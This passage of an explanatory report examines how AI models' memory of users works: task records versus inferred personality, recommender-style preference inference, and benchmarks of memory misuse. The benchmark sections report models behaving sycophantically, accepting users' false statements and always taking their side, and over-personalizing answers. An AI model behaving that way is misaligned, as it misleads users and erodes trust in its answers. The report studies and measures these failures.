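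Assistants also apply entries too widely. Renata's one-page rule suits applications for industry jobs, but it would weaken an application for an academic post, where employers expect a full list of publications. In a case from Zhuang and colleagues, a user asks for meeting notes in Obsidian, a note-taking program, but the memory records that this user usually works in Notion, a rival program. If the second model treats the habit as a rule, it stops an action the user explicitly requested. Training reduced such mistakes, but only 81.2% of the trained model's interruptions resolved a real conflict.

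Records of past tasks can mislead an assistant in the same way. Qin and colleagues describe Aino, a ceramic artist, who asks an assistant to return one item that matches her "family-support context", using the same refund process as before. The assistant finds an earlier return connected with her father's help on studio repairs. It should reuse only the refund process from that return, but it also copies the choice of item and sends back the wrong logbook.

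A short entry may omit a detail that a later step needs. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 701 tasks in which each part depends on earlier ones. In one shopping task, an agent buys a television and later has to choose a stand that fits it. In the travel tasks, people join a trip one by one with requests such as a hotel rated at least two levels above Rebecca's. The agent needs exact records of decisions and stated wishes for these tasks, but not a model of anyone's character.

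The best system averaged a success rate of only 20% across the five kinds of task, and no system completed a single group trip. Partial success was much more common. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working from the full history, made 79% of the purchases correctly but completed only 12% of the shopping tasks, because a task counted as a success only if every purchase was correct.

He and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with different kinds of memory. On group travel, it satisfied 52% of the constraints when it had the full history and 50% when it searched the original records. With Mem0, which condenses the history into short entries, it satisfied 24%. Condensing helped when the history was very long. In web research, where the histories averaged more than 120,000 tokens, Mem0 raised the success rate from 6% to 24%, although a keyword search of the original records reached 28%.

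GPT-5-mini is far behind the best models of late 2026, so the low scores are a poor guide to what a current assistant could do. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reran the travel tasks with an even smaller model, whose own ability was so limited that it satisfied at most 4% of the constraints with any kind of memory. The comparisons made with GPT-5-mini are more useful, and they suggest that an entry should link to the original text so the assistant can look up a measurement or a price.

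Task records also help little outside the work they came from. Renata's task memory contains a job application, a CV format and a spelling rule, none of which would help her choose a flat. The most useful thing she has told the assistant for that decision is that she has to live within an hour of her mother, which is a stated personal fact.

### Does the right procedure depend on the person?

Qin and colleagues argue that an assistant can't manage memories of the work and of the person separately, because doing the work often depends on knowing the person. In one of their tasks, Lauren, who works in online games, asks the assistant to move an order from her personal card to the payment method that matches her work. The assistant has to confirm that the order is still pending and then look up the available methods. The lookup returns three work cards, and the assistant can pick the right one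 only if it knows that her job includes player safety and data protection.

Their benchmark, PraxisMemBench (October 2026), tests this with 20 simulated users who each have 25 sessions with the assistant. One user's sessions run from January to December. In 140 of the 500 sessions, the user asks what the assistant remembers. In the other 360, the assistant has to do something, such as return a purchase or resolve a support ticket, and 303 of these need both kinds of memory. Users leave out details they gave in earlier sessions, and the assistant's mistakes carry over into later ones.

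The system with separate stores had no links between them. It completed 84.6% of the tasks that needed only one store, 79.2% of the 303 that needed both, and 77.9% of those where a personal fact determined how the procedure should go. It found each kind of information more often in the tasks where it did worst, so missing memories don't explain the drop. In 59 of its 103 failures on those tasks, it retrieved both kinds of information but not the connection between them.

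This supports the objection, though less firmly than the percentages suggest. Only 46 tasks needed a single store, and the researchers ran each system once, so a gap of under seven points could easily have been somewhat larger or smaller.

Scores for whole sessions vary much more. To succeed in a session that involved a task, an assistant had to score at least 75% on each kind of memory the session tested.

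| Memory | Successful sessions |
|---|---|
| The exact memories needed, supplied by the researchers | 86.2% |
| PraxisMem, a model trained to manage memory | 40.8% |
| The original history, up to 128,000 tokens | 27.4% |
| Hermes, an agent with its own memory | 21.0% |
| Claude Code's own memory | 20.6% |
| Two separate stores | 10.9% |

Qwen3.7-Plus did the tasks in every row, including the one for Claude Code, so the 20.6% measures how well a different company's model did with Claude Code's memory files. The choice of model can matter a great deal. On eight of the users, the score of OpenClaw, another agent that manages its own memory, rose from 10.0% to 31.0% when the researchers gave it a stronger model.

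PraxisMem's lead comes partly from links that the two separate stores lacked. It keeps the user's current details in one file and procedures in others, and it records dated events that connect them. The researchers trained it on 20 other simulated users, rewarding it for writing the right information in the right place. When they rewarded only the content, it succeeded in 23.5% of sessions on the same eight users, compared with 43.1% after the full training. It also had an advantage because the researchers had constructed the training users in the same way as the test users, although the applications were different.

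The objection would favour a person model only if the assistant had inferred the personal memories, but the simulated users stated them outright. If a detail had changed, the instructions told the simulated user to give the old version, the reason for the change and the new version. The profiles include entries on personality, covering social orientation, spending style, sense of responsibility and negative traits, and one user, Maya, asks the assistant twice how her sense of responsibility has changed. But the assistant knows about these traits because the users described them, so they are stated personal facts.

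The assistant does have to make inferences when it uses those facts. Lauren never said which card to use, so the assistant has to work that out from what she said about her job. It can do this while handling the order, without storing any new conclusion about her. It could then save the result as a task record that includes the reason: "Charged to the trust-and-safety card because the order was for that work." This entry shows how the choice of card follows from Lauren's work, and she can check both the card and the reason.

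PraxisMemBench therefore supports linking personal facts that users state to the procedures those facts affect, but it can't show how well that would work with people who say less about themselves. A real user like Lauren might never mention her job, so the assistant would have to ask about the card or guess from her usual purchases.

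## Inferring preferences and personality from behaviour

An assistant that lacks a fact about its user has to ask for it or infer it. Designers have disagreed since the 1970s about which is better, and the early arguments still apply to systems built on language models.

### Librarians and tutors

*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) described Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and suggested novels. Grundy had almost no information about a new user, so it relied on stereotypes, or sets of characteristics that tend to go together. A judge, for example, is probably over forty, well educated and fairly affluent. Events that Rich called triggers activated a stereotype. When a user typed the name John Greene, "John" activated the stereotype for men, and Grundy predicted that he tolerated violence and suffering in a story, liked suspense and fast plots, and disliked romance.

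Grundy stored each belief about a user as an attribute and a value, along with a confidence rating and the reasons for the belief. If a user turned down a thriller, the program could look up why it had suggested one and treat those reasons as suspect. ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana" after a request for similar bands, without recording a confidence rating or a reason.

Rich preferred inference to questions partly because long questionnaires are tedious. She also doubted the answers, citing experiments in which people misreported their own thinking and others in which they described themselves by whatever set them apart from their group. In tests reported in *Building and Exploiting User Models* (Rich, 1979), stereotypes were imperfect but helped Grundy build useful models of its users.

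John Self, who worked on tutoring software, gave nearly the opposite advice about a decade later. Designers were trying to build "student models", records of what each student knew and misunderstood, which was proving extremely hard. Self urged them to get students to provide the information the program needed instead of guessing it. He also told them not to diagnose what they couldn't treat. If a program gives the same lesson on subtraction whatever caused the wrong answer, its designers have no reason to make it work out the cause.

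That second rule is a good test for an inferred disposition. Before an assistant stores "avoids conflict" about Renata, its designer could ask how the entry would change what the assistant does. The entry adds nothing if the assistant would only offer gentler drafts when she asks for them, but if it would leave salary out of a letter she hasn't discussed yet, the entry matters a great deal, and so does the chance that it's wrong.

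### Counting what people do

Recommender systems choose films, products or posts for millions of people and can't interview them all. Many rely on implicit feedback, which is behaviour such as clicks and repeat viewing, read as evidence of preference. Yifan Hu, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky published an influential way of doing this in 2008, using records of television viewing. If n is the number of times a user has watched a programme, the method assigns a preference p and a confidence c:

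p = 1 if n > 0, and p = 0 if n = 0

c = 1 + αn

The constant α sets how quickly confidence grows, and the researchers got good results with α = 40. With that value, a programme someone has watched three times gets a preference of 1 with a confidence of 121. A programme they have never watched gets a preference of 0 with a confidence of only 1, because they may not know it exists.

The system then gives every user a list of numbers x and every programme a list of numbers y, choosing them so that the product x·y comes close to p. It minimises

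Σ c(p − x·y)²

plus a penalty that keeps the numbers small. A mistake about the programme watched three times costs 121 times as much as the same mistake about the unwatched one. To make a recommendation, the system looks for unwatched programmes with a high x·y.

This formula's confidence value rises with every repetition, whatever caused the behaviour. A click on a headline shows that the headline was tempting, but the reader may have hated the article. If a father plays the same cartoon thirty times for his daughter, the formula gives him a preference of 1 for it, with a confidence of 1,201. Hu, Koren and Volinsky acknowledged the problem, citing purchases made as gifts and viewers who had fallen asleep in front of the television. Renata's three requests for a gentler email would count as three pieces of evidence, although all three concerned the same message to a manager.

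Such mistakes do limited harm in a recommender. The father sees an unwanted cartoon in his list and ignores it, and the numbers in x don't describe his character. A language model can turn the same behaviour into a sentence about him, which an assistant may then use when he asks about something unrelated.

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) required much more evidence before accepting a preference inferred from behaviour in *PersonaMem-v3*, a test of personal assistants built from over a million anonymized social-media events. They had GPT-5.5 propose up to three preferences that might explain an event. A proposed preference then gained one point for each later event that supported it explicitly, such as liking or saving a post, and half a point for each that supported it implicitly, such as lingering on a post. To count as long-term, a preference needed 20 points from explicit evidence or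 50 from implicit evidence, so implicit evidence alone had to include 100 supporting events.

Nearly 64% of the events were skips, where the user scrolled past a post. The researchers never treated one skip as a dislike, because the user might have been busy or distracted, but many similar skips within a short time could count as one. For deeper motives, the model also had to consider more ordinary explanations, including trends, mood, habitual scrolling and what the platform's algorithm showed. The researchers planted decoy preferences to test whether the model accepted links too readily. They chose the thresholds by trial and error for this one dataset, so the threshold of 100 isn't a general rule. Still, three rewrites of an email would fall far short of any similar threshold.

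### How a language model writes a profile

A language model usually builds a profile by rewriting it again and again. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, an earlier test in the same series, describe the procedure with two formulas:

Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁)

ŷ = f(M_T, q)

The chat history is cut into chunks. At each step, the model reads the next chunk and the current profile, then writes a new profile. When the user asks a question, the same model answers from the final profile, without seeing the chats. In this experiment, each chunk had up to 5,000 tokens and the profile up to 2,048.

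The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to do this by rewarding it when its profile led to a correctly personalized answer. It answered 55.2% of four-option questions correctly. The same model, trained to read the whole 32,000-token history, reached 53.8%, and GPT-5-Chat, which had no special training for the task, reached 45.6%. So a page or two of text can preserve most of what these questions require. However, the training and test users came from the same generator, which gave the trained models an advantage over GPT-5-Chat.

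In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang and colleagues used a plain instruction, rather than special training, to have the model maintain its memory of the user by adding, editing, removing and merging entries. The model kept only the resulting profile, not a log of activity. Each update dropped or reworded about 14% of the lines. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, 83% of the ideas that had entered the profile remained at the end. Doubling the limit raised this to 91% but barely changed overall accuracy, which suggests that forgetting wasn't the main problem.

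Repeated rewriting also separates a conclusion from its evidence. Suppose one chunk contains Renata's email and the model writes "avoids conflict". In the next chunk she argues fiercely with her landlord. The model must then weigh one argument against a general statement, with no record that the statement rests on one email. Grundy's stored reasons would have helped here. A sample profile from *PersonaMem-v2* has the same weakness. It includes a mild pollen allergy and the user's view of cooking as "a way to reflect on patience and harmony", without showing where either came from.

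### How well models infer unstated preferences

The simulated users in *PersonaMem-v2* reveal their preferences while asking for something else, such as help polishing an email that mentions what they like to eat. The OpenAI models that Jiang and colleagues tested chose the personalized answer in 37% to 48% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. Removing conversations unrelated to the user's preferences made no significant difference, so the models had more trouble interpreting the evidence than finding it.

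Accuracy depended on how typical the user was. The models reached 48.9% when a preference fitted the stereotype for someone of that background, 41.6% when it was neutral, and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. They were partly relying on stereotypes, as Grundy did with the name John, but theirs were not written down where a user or designer could inspect them. The models were least accurate for people with unusual tastes, who gain most from a memory of what they are actually like.

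The models also had trouble telling whose preference they were reading. They identified users' own preferences in 42.1% of cases, but only 17.5% when they had to separate the user's preferences from someone else's. This is the father's cartoon problem again, and it's common because people ask assistants to edit a friend's letter or find a present for a colleague.

Simulated users tend to make their preferences more obvious than real users do, so Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built *AlpsBench* from 2,500 dialogues in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. People checked which entries a memory should contain for each dialogue. Extraction was scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's entries that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct entries that the system found). The best model, DeepSeek-v3.2, scored 0.67, not far below the 0.76 at which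 human annotators' own lists matched each other. DeepSeek-v3.2 had also drafted the entries that the annotators checked, and it judged the results, so its narrow lead over GPT-5.2 is weak evidence that it extracts entries better.

Every model missed more of the information that users gave indirectly. DeepSeek-v3.2 found 54% of direct entries and 47% of indirect ones, while GPT-4.1-mini found 55% of direct entries and almost no indirect ones. A company that uses a small, cheap model for extraction may therefore end up with a store of stated facts without intending to.

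Systems designed for memory usually made the opposite mistake and stored too much. Xiao and colleagues tested several of them, all running on GPT-4.1-mini. EverMemOS found 93% of the entries on a human-checked list, but only 5% of the entries it stored were on that list. Mem0 had the best precision, with 45% of its entries on the list. Some of the unmatched entries may have been true but trivial, and the figures would probably improve with a stronger model.

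Role-play caused particular trouble. If a middle-aged professional has pretended to be a student in a game, the assistant shouldn't describe them as a student when it drafts their CV. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept fiction and fact apart in 84% of such tests and Gemini 3 Flash in 30%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 26% by itself, and none of the memory systems built on it scored above 22%.

### Predicting what real people do next

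An answer key written by a language model can be wrong about the user. A better check is to predict something a real person later did. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used the histories of Amazon reviewers, some with more than a thousand reviews. One task was to predict how many stars a reviewer would give a product.

Past behaviour helped predict ratings when it involved related products. When GPT-5 predicted reviewers' ratings of home and kitchen products, its average error was 0.43 stars with no memory of the reviewer and 0.30 with a record of their electronics reviews. A record of their book reviews hardly reduced the error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that buyers of electronics and kitchenware care about some of the same things, such as brand and durability.

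The best way to store the history depended on the task. GPT-5 predicted star ratings for books most accurately from the full history, where many weak clues add up. Condensed memories were better for ranking books by how much the reviewer would like them. The reviewers are unusually prolific, so an assistant would have much less evidence about most people.

*PersonaMem-v3* includes a similar test, in which a system ranks 16 posts and the correct answer is a post the user later engaged with. Scores ranged from 25% to 35% on a measure that gives more credit for ranking the correct post nearer the top. When the task was to recommend posts that served a hidden motive, such as a private worry or an unmet need, no system scored above 25%. GPT-5.5 had inferred those motives, so a low score could mean that the system missed the motive or that the answer key was wrong. To protect privacy, each "user"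 also combines behaviour from about ten real people with similar interests, which may have removed some of the consistency that makes one person predictable.

### When the preference changes

Even a correct inference can go out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Some users mention a life event that has changed their preferences, but don't say what they now prefer. For example, one user enjoys Socratic discussion but wants direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive. Each question offers five possible replies, and where a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

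All 25 models in the main test chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. It made up 29% of their wrong answers on average, rather than the expected 25%. The models were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. The best model scored 52.8% overall, but the test included only questions that five models had got wrong without the history, so the scores don't show how often an assistant would fail in normal use.

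Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, answered 27% and 58% of questions correctly on a smaller test of 200 questions when given only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change in preference raised the scores by 22 and 11 points, which helped more than any of the memory methods. Having the models write notes first and answer from those lowered the scores to 21.5% and 42%, despite instructions to record changed preferences.

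Li and colleagues also collected evidence against having assistants update their profiles more boldly after a life event. They followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six relevant preferences before and after an event they had planned. Two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale in only 17.5% of cases. Most new chief executives who liked Socratic discussion may go on liking it. In the benchmark, 59% of the questions involve a changed preference, so a model tuned to do well on it could learn to infer changes that usually don't happen.

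### Reading personality from conversation

Personality is harder to check than a preference, because no single choice shows whether someone is conscientious. Most studies use the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and compare a model's ratings with people's answers to a questionnaire. They report the correlation r, which is 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly.

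In early work using Facebook data, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) reported that a statistical model predicted people's personality questionnaire scores from the pages they had liked with an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for ratings by their friends. The model's training data came from tens of thousands of people who had both liked pages and taken the questionnaire. A language model that rates a stranger from a conversation normally has no such training. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate people from their Facebook posts, the correlations were between 0.29 and 0.33.

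Zhu, Jin and Coifman (*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, 2025) used 555 interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Three models (GPT-4.1 Mini, a version of Llama 3.3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1) read the transcripts and predicted each person's answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire. The researchers excluded people with incomplete answers and compared predicted with actual answers for the remaining 518. The highest correlation for a single item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy". The highest for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and some correlations were negative.

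The models were far more consistent than accurate. When the researchers ran GPT-4o Mini three times on the same interviews, its trait scores barely changed, so a company can't detect a bad personality inference by running the model again and comparing the results. The models also rated people too generously. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, they put nearly 300 more people in the top band than the hundred or so who rated themselves that highly.

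Matšenas and colleagues got better results from a chatbot designed to assess personality. It asked 33 people 20 open questions, four for each trait, such as whether they would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. It could follow up on vague answers. A second model then scored all the conversations, and the participants filled in a 50-item questionnaire.

The chatbot's ratings matched the questionnaire best for extraversion, with a correlation of 0.58, and worst for agreeableness, at 0.38. Correlations for the other three traits were between 0.42 and 0.46.

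These numbers are imprecise because the study had only 33 participants. Standard 95% intervals run from about 0.30 to 0.77 for extraversion and from 0.04 to 0.64 for agreeableness. The participants were mostly young and educated, and all talked to the chatbot before taking the questionnaire, so the conversation may have influenced their answers.

The two studies differ in their questions, models, participants and questionnaires, so they can't show which difference mattered most. A 2024 experiment by Peters, Cerf and Matz isolates the effect of the questions, because the same model, GPT-4, held every conversation. Its personality ratings correlated with self-reports at about 0.44 on average when it tried to draw out personality, about 0.22 when it put more emphasis on natural conversation, and about 0.12 when it behaved like an ordinary helpful assistant. An assistant's memory has to be built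 from ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, which don't usually reveal much about personality.

Models may infer personality better when people talk at length about themselves. In another 2024 project, Park and colleagues gave a language model two-hour interviews with more than a thousand people about their lives, and it reproduced their answers to personality questionnaires much more closely than the models in Zhu's study did. GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ran the 20-question chatbot, are also well behind the systems of late 2026, so 0.27 is not a limit on what a current model could infer, though even a better model can't recover a trait from a conversation that contains no sign of it.

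### The trouble with self-reports

The questionnaire that Zhu and colleagues used has just two items per trait, and random error in such a short test lowers every correlation with it. If its reliability were 0.6 (where 1 means no random error), a measured correlation of 0.25 would correspond to about 0.32 with an error-free version. That increase is modest, so the short questionnaire can't be the main reason the correlations are weak.

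People may also be wrong about themselves, as Rich argued when she chose inference over questions. Someone who thinks of herself as easy-going may have colleagues who disagree. This makes the case for storing inferred dispositions harder to test. An assistant that perfectly matched the user's answers to the questionnaire would have learned only what the user could have told it in five minutes. Inference would be more valuable where people misjudge themselves, but there a correct inference would count as an error because it contradicted the user's answers. Ratings by friends or records of later behaviour would make a better test.

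A user's agreement that a profile sounds right doesn't prove it accurate either. Participants in the 2026 study rated both the chatbot's profile and the questionnaire's result at about four out of five for accuracy on every trait, yet the two methods gave significantly different average scores for agreeableness and extraversion. People seem willing to accept more than one description of themselves, so a user who leaves "avoids conflict" in the assistant's memory hasn't necessarily confirmed that it's true.

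### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation describes a group, but a memory entry describes one person. Suppose an assistant rates someone as more anxious than the median, the middle person in the population. If the ratings and the true scores are normally distributed (they follow the familiar bell curve), the probability that the person really is above the median is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

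with the angle in radians. The formula follows from the chance that both scores are above the median, which is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π. Half of all people get a rating above the median, so dividing by 1/2 gives the result.

| Correlation | Source of the figure | Chance that the rating is on the right side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No information | 50% |
| 0.12 | Ordinary assistant conversation, 2024 | 54% |
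| 0.27 | Best single item, 555 interviews | 59% |
| 0.38 | Agreeableness, 20-question chatbot | 62% |
| 0.58 | Extraversion, 20-question chatbot | 70% |

The percentages are approximate because questionnaire answers on a five-point scale aren't exactly normally distributed. They are also calculated as if self-reports were accurate. Even so, an assistant that wrote "more anxious than most" based on a 0.27 correlation would be wrong for about four in ten of the people it described that way.

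A careful system could store a trait only when its rating is extreme. If it stored only the top tenth of its ratings, about 69% of those people would be above the median for the trait at a correlation of 0.27, and nearly 90% at 0.58. That's a real gain, but "above the median" is a much weaker claim than "anxious". The system would also need to rely on its ratings rather than on how confident the model sounds. Matšenas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether its personality estimates were right.

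### From a trait to a single act

Even if the assistant gets the trait right, it still has to predict what the user will want on a particular occasion, and psychologists argued for decades about how useful traits are for such predictions. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence and concluded that personality measures rarely correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in a specific situation. For example, a child who cheats on a test may be honest at home. Mischel thought psychologists had greatly overrated broad traits and paid too little attention to circumstances.

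One reply came from Seymour Epstein, who argued in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of anything, just as one question is a poor exam. When Epstein averaged people's behaviour over many days, it became much more consistent. A simple model shows why. If a trait correlates with each single act at λ, and the acts have nothing else in common, then it correlates with the average of k acts at

λ√k / √(1 + (k − 1)λ²)

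If a trait correlates 0.30 with a single act (λ = 0.3), it correlates 0.71 with the average of ten acts and 0.86 with the average of thirty. Situations also predict single acts only modestly. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of some famous experiments on the power of situations into correlations and got about 0.4.

Mischel later accepted that people are consistent, but in how they respond to particular situations. He and Yuichi Shoda studied children at a summer camp. One child might become aggressive when an adult warned him but not when other children teased him, while another might do the reverse, and both could have the same average level of aggression. Each child's pattern was fairly stable, but a single trait score would hide it.

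The averaging argument supports some uses of a person model in an assistant. If Renata has it draft two hundred emails a year, a correct belief that she prefers a gentle tone will improve the average draft, and she can fix the few that come out too soft. The same belief helps much less with her reply to a job offer, because she will send it only once.

The evidence for the belief is weak for the same reason. Her three rewrites are closer to one act than to three, and in the simple model any two acts correlate at only λ², which is 0.09 when λ is 0.3. If Renata was gentler than most people in that email, the chance that she would also be gentler than most in a salary negotiation is about 53%. An entry such as "asked for a softer tone when resigning to her manager" implies nothing about the negotiation, but it would help with the next email to him.

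## Whether people get better answers when memory is used

An assistant can remember a fact correctly and give a worse answer because of it. Suppose Renata, who works on hospital budgets, asks how a heat pump works, and the assistant compares it to a budget. It has recalled her job correctly, but her job may be irrelevant to the question, and she may have wanted a plain explanation. Evaluations therefore need to test separately whether an assistant recalls a fact, whether it uses the fact correctly, and whether the user prefers the answer. Researchers have mostly tested recall, because a question such as "Where does this user work?" has a right answer.

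### Good recall doesn't guarantee good use

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests several memory systems on recall and on over-personalization, which it divides into three forms. Irrelevance means bringing in personal details that the question doesn't call for. If a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, a good answer leaves cooking out. Repetition means using the same details to answer different questions, so the answers become alike. Sycophancy here includes accepting a user's false statements, confirming things the user never told the assistant, and always taking the user's side in a moral dispute. The benchmark has 1,700 generated cases about 20 users, and human reviewers checked every case.

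These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, with higher scores better in both columns:

| Memory | Recall | Avoiding over-personalization |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 83.1 |
| Plain search | 48.7 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 6.1 | 46.3 |
| MemU | 56.8 | 40.5 |
| MemOS | 77.9 | 41.9 |

MemOS had by far the best recall but nearly the worst score for over-personalization. Mem0's very low recall probably reflects how the researchers set it up, since *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) reports a word-overlap score for Mem0 nearly four times as high on the same recall test with the same model.

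Across six models, adding memory lowered the over-personalization score, where higher is better, by 26% to 61%. Part of that drop is built into the test. An assistant without memory can't bring up the user's cooking in answers to unrelated questions, so it scores almost 100 on them without having to judge what is relevant. The repetition score is also crude. It is 1 minus the average similarity between answers, so it penalizes an assistant for mentioning a user's bad knee in two answers about exercise, even if both answers need it.

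The researchers also found that the systems usually retrieved some memories even when a question had nothing to do with the user's history. The models then gave each word of memory, on average, more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. Filtering or condensing the memories helped, but the methods that raised the over-personalization score most, by up to 20%, often lowered recall, by up to 8.5%.

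### What people prefer when the memories are their own

Neither score measures which answer the user would prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to judge answers to their own questions, written with and without their memories. Each participant ran a prompt in their ChatGPT account that produced a list of recent questions and a profile of their habits, tastes and personality. The prompt allowed ChatGPT to make reasonable inferences. Participants could edit the result, and they added events from the past month.

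For each question, the software retrieved nine memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote one answer using the memories and one without them. The labels didn't reveal which answer used memories, although the personal details often would have. After removing unreliable responses, the researchers had 821 judgments from 87 people.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
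|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary: use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive: always look for ways to connect the question to the user | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The gaps in the first two rows are about three percentage points, which could easily be chance even if a single row contained all 821 judgments. The gap of nearly 15 points under aggressive instructions is much harder to explain by chance.

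Results also differed by model. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memory for GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%) and Claude Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%), but the answer without memory for Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5% to 30.7%). No weighted average of these three results matches the overall figures for ordinary instructions. The per-model and overall figures presumably come from different sets of judgments, so the per-model figures are only a rough guide.

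People's preferences weren't entirely stable, either. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and chose the same side 68% of the time. When they had first called an answer "much better", they chose it again 74% of the time.

### Unwarranted assumptions

To find out what drove the choices, the researchers took 291 comparisons in which the participant had called one answer much better. They fitted a model of the form

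p = σ(b + w·x)

where p is the probability that the user prefers the answer with memory, x is a list of 12 features of the comparison, w gives each feature a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. One feature was "unwarranted personal assumptions", the degree to which an answer assumes more about the user than the question establishes.

With the other features held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in unwarranted assumptions lowered the odds that the user preferred the answer that used memory by about 18%. The same increase in a separate measure of whether the memories justified the assumptions raised those odds by about 38%. People seem to accept personal assumptions backed by good evidence and dislike the rest. Inferred preferences and dispositions are the memory entries most likely to lack such evidence.

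These effects are uncertain because they come from one statistical fit to a small sample. Having more headings than the other answer had a larger effect, nearly doubling an answer's odds of being preferred. Length also raised the odds, so people were partly judging the layout.

In two of the comparisons, participants reacted differently to the use of memory. One asked whether to "watch them in one sitting", without naming the films. A memory showed that they were the Tom Holland Spider-Man trilogy, and the participant slightly preferred the answer that used it. Another asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The answer with memory put the main block of work between noon and two, because the profile described noon as the user's most productive time. This participant much preferred the answer without memory. Neither participant gave a reason, but the first memory supplied a fact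 missing from the question, while the second was a generalization that ChatGPT may have inferred.

### Automatic judges like memory more than users do

Developers often use a language model to grade answers because asking people is slow and expensive. In the 291 clear cases, users chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. Given the same memories and answers, GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time. Skywork, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), chose it 81% of the time. When the researchers withheld the memories, Skywork chose it only 20% of the time, so it seems to have given higher scores to answers that matched the memories. A company that tuned its assistant to score well with such a model could easily make it personalize answers more than its users want.

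The percentages in this study don't show how often memory helps in everyday use. For each participant, a language model screened 100 pairs of answers, and the participant saw only the 15 in which memory had made the largest well-supported difference, so questions where memory changed little mostly dropped out. The researchers also tried to exclude questions that depended on an earlier conversation or an uploaded file, where a record of past work should be most useful. The results therefore apply mainly to memories that describe a person's habits, tastes and recent life, and are much weaker evidence about task records.

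Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had people choose the relevant facts about each user, which removed one possible cause of bad answers. Models then wrote answers using only those facts. Raters still judged 54.6% of the personalized answers equal to or worse than generic ones. However, the raters were judging on behalf of users they didn't know, who might have judged the answers differently.

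Human raters considered about 20% of the facts relevant to a given question, while the five models marked between 40% and 60% as relevant. Training one small model on the raters' choices raised the share of its selected facts that people also considered relevant from 27% to 61%.

### Cases designed to make memory fail

Pulipaka and colleagues found much higher failure rates in PersistBench, with medians of 53% for irrelevant use of memory and about 97% for sycophancy, but they had searched for cases that would produce these failures. A language model wrote a set of memories and a question, three other models answered, and a judge model scored how badly the memories had distorted the answers. The search then produced new variations of the most damaging cases. The researchers tested the worst ones on three more models, and people checked that each case was realistic.

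A model failed a question if any of its three attempts produced a bad answer, so a model with a 53% failure rate could be giving bad answers in as few as 22% of attempts (1 − (1 − 0.22)³ ≈ 0.53). When the researchers gave each question a random set of memories from another case, irrelevant use fell by a factor of two to twelve. The high failure rates therefore depend on particular pairings of memory and question, and how often those pairings occur in real accounts is unknown.

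PersistBench also has 100 control cases in which memory helps, alongside 200 cases for each kind of failure. Most of the control cases require the model to combine several stored facts. The median failure rate on the control cases was 16.5%, although the models had only one attempt here, and using only some of the relevant memories counted as a failure.

| Model | Irrelevant use | Sycophancy | Failed control cases |
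|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |

GPT-4o's low rate of irrelevant use is less impressive because it also failed more than half of the control cases, where memory would have helped. Claude Opus 4.5 used helpful memories well while bringing in few irrelevant ones. Telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced misuse but also suppressed useful personalization. Telling them instead to sort memories by relevance and never treat a user's beliefs as facts gave a better balance.

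### Ignore, support or dominate

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) breaks the decision down further in a test called RPEval, which classifies a stored preference as irrelevant, supporting or dominant for a given request. The assistant should ignore an irrelevant preference, use a supporting one to add some suggestions to the general ones, and let a dominant one determine the whole answer. For example, a vegetarian diet should dominate a request for a recipe. A love of strong rhythms should have no effect on a request for music to fall asleep to, but an assistant that searches for memories about music will find that preference and may recommend something fast.

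People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time. The four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, despite instructions to consider whether each preference applied. GPT-5 was right in 82% of cases where a preference should dominate, but in only 12% of cases where it should be ignored. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the smallest model scored lowest, so their evidence for that trend is mixed.

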